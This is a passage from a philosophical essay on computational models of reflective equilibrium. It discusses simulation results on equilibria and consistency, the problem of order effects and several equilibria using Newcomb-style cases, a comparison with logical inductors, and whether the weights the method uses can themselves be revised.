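Freivogel and Cacean ran a much larger test. According to the *Introduction* to their report, they generated 200 random sets of arguments over six to nine sentences, with 20 random starting points for each number of sentences. They combined these with 36 weightings and four versions of the model, for a total of 576,000 set-ups. Two versions keep the squares in the three measures, and the other two, called "linear", leave them out. In one version of each kind, the person compares all possible theories or commitments at each step, as in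 the original model. In the other, she can change her attitude to only one sentence at a time, which is closer to what people can manage.

The table below draws on their chapters *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and *Full RE States* and their results about consistency. It counts each distinct end point of a set-up once.

| Result | Original | Linear | Original, one change at a time | Linear, one change at a time |
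|---|---|---|---|---|
| End points with the best possible score | 76% | 73% | 33% | 45% |
| Best-scoring combinations that the process reached | 49% | 33% | 27% | 14% |
| End points in full equilibrium | 9% | 23% | 5% | 20% |
| End points with consistent commitments | 73% | 73% | 69% | 82% |
| The same, from inconsistent starts | 46% | 42% | 45% | 64% |

Full equilibrium is far rarer here than in the first tests. The weights explain only part of the difference, since even at the two settings closest to the original weights, Freivogel and Cacean found full equilibrium in only 15% and 31% of the original model's end points. The sentences probably matter more. Beisbart and colleagues' example contains two principles that each settle six of the seven sentences, and random arguments seldom produce principles that powerful. It is hard to say whether real philosophical topics contain such principles,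 and the answer would affect how much to expect from the method.

The results on consistency are also weaker than a defender might hope. In the original version, more than half of the end points reached from contradictory commitments were still contradictory, and about 4% of those reached from consistent commitments had become contradictory. In the linear versions, reversing a commitment to match the theory raises account by as much as it lowers faithfulness, before weighting. If account has the larger weight, the person therefore always adopts the theory's position, and because theories are consistent, so are her final commitments. Every linear end point with such weights was consistent. The original version uses squares, so a single misfit lowers account only slightly, and a contradiction can survive even when account has the larger weight.

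Freivogel and Cacean draw no general conclusion about which version is best, because performance depends heavily on the weights and the list of sentences. They also caution against extending their results to longer lists. A published reconstruction of one paper on the trolley problem, which asks whether one may kill one person to save several, needs 25 sentences. With a list that long, the original model would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments each time the person revised them.

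These simulations concern one person at a time. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model to study a whole community. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

### Where one starts and where one ends

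Critics have long complained that the method gives back whatever prejudices people put in. Richard Brandt, for example, argued that it is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight faithfulness is given, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the judgments Rawls called initial "fixed points" remain open to revision. Both replies are correct, but resistance to revision is only part of the difficulty.

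Suppose two people use the original weights. One starts with One-box and Medicine, the other with Smoke and Medicine. Neither has considered the other's case, and their judgments don't conflict. The first adopts Sign and the second adopts Cause, each with a perfect score of 1, and they now disagree about both cases. Neither had to give up any judgments, so the disagreement isn't due to clinging to prejudice. They disagree because they happened to meet the puzzles in a different order.

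They should have considered more cases before choosing a theory, but someone who starts with all three judgments faces a tie. Further cases might break the tie, but only if people's judgments about those cases favour one principle.

The model needs faithfulness because without it, a person could reach a perfect fit by discarding all her judgments and accepting whatever some simple theory implies. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position. Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for staying close to the initial commitments: they may have some credibility of their own, and someone who abandons too many has changed the subject. The second reason holds even if the judgments are bad, but the first needs support from outside the model, which treats every initial commitment as equally credible. It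 would be easy to build a version that weights commitments differently, but someone would have to supply the weights.

Having several equilibria is not a serious problem if there is no fact about which rule of choice is rational. If there is such a fact, at least one of the two people above is wrong, and she can't tell from her perfect score.

The fixed list of sentences and arguments is a more serious limitation for an account of philosophy. Beisbart and colleagues point out that the arguments may rely on background theories, which would bring the model closer to wide reflective equilibrium. But the person can't revise those theories, add a sentence or strike out an argument. Defenders of Sign often strike out an argument by saying that a smoker who notices her own craving already has the bad news about her gene, so smoking is no further sign of cancer. The model has no step for that reply.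 It also couldn't describe how philosophers came to distinguish Sign from Cause, since both have to be on the list from the start.

### Compared with a logical inductor

| | Reflective equilibrium model | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Commitments and theory | Probabilities, and which traders have money |
| What stays the same | Sentences, arguments and score | Language, the theory it learns from, and the criterion |
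| What prompts a correction | A poor fit between commitments and theory | Proofs, and trades that would exploit its prices |
| What the mathematics guarantees | The score never falls, and the process stops | Probabilities converge, and go to 1 for every theorem |

The person in the model can revise principles about how to reason or choose, including ones she began with. She can drop a rule of inference because it conflicts with too many inferences she accepts, as Goodman wanted. A logical inductor also stops relying on prediction methods that lose money, but its standard for what counts as losing never changes. Given that fixed standard, its probabilities for provable statements provably approach 1. No comparable theorem applies to the reflective equilibrium model. Its score measures only how well a person's views fit together and how far they have moved from her initial views, so her views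 can score better while becoming less true.

The model can stop after a few steps partly because it leaves out logical uncertainty. When the person considers a theory, she knows everything that follows from it by the listed arguments, whereas a philosopher may need years to discover that two attractive principles conflict.

Still, the model doesn't let the person revise every standard either. She can abandon Sign or Cause, but she judges both by a score she can't change.

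### Putting the weights up for revision

Beisbart and colleagues consider several ways to set the weights. The method might prescribe them, they might vary with the topic, or each person might choose her own. Letting each person choose covers more of the ways people change their minds, but then the method gives little specific advice and may look arbitrary. In the example, one set of weights leads the person to give up a judgment for a principle, and the other leads her to reject both principles.

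She could try to revise the weights as she revises everything else. If we add the sentence "faithfulness should count for more" to the list, she might come to accept it, but the process would still use the old weights. Similarly, an inductor's algorithm stays the same whatever probability it gives to a sentence endorsing its criterion.

She could also choose the weights that give her the highest score. The score is a weighted average of three numbers, so it is highest when all the weight goes to the largest of them. At the end point with Sign, account and systematicity are both 1 and faithfulness is 0.96, so she would give faithfulness no weight. But then Cause, or even Medicine alone, would also earn a perfect score once she accepted exactly what it implies, and her initial judgments would no longer matter. Freivogel and Cacean left this setting out of their simulations because, as their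 *Introduction* explains, it breaks the model.

A more promising approach is to judge weights by their results. Beisbart and colleagues suggest looking for weights that make the model's output as plausible as possible and match what supporters of the method expect. This amounts to reflective equilibrium one level up, with the weighting as the theory and verdicts such as "someone who starts with a contradiction should end without one" as the commitments. People could compare weightings in simulations and change any that gave bad results.

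They would also have to decide how many verdicts to give up for a simpler rule about weights, and how closely to stick to their first opinions. Those decisions require another set of weights. They could revise these weights at a third level, but the revision at each level uses some weights that it does not revise.

Sometimes the choice of weights makes no difference. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several weightings all have the same best-scoring combinations, so does every weighted average of them. People who favour different weights can therefore check whether their disagreement matters before trying to resolve it. It doesn't matter for the person who started with One-box and Medicine, because Sign, with everything it implies, is the best-scoring combination whenever all three weights are above zero. The same is true of Cause for the person who started with Smoke and Medicine. These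 two people would therefore disagree about Newcomb's problem even if they agreed about the weights.
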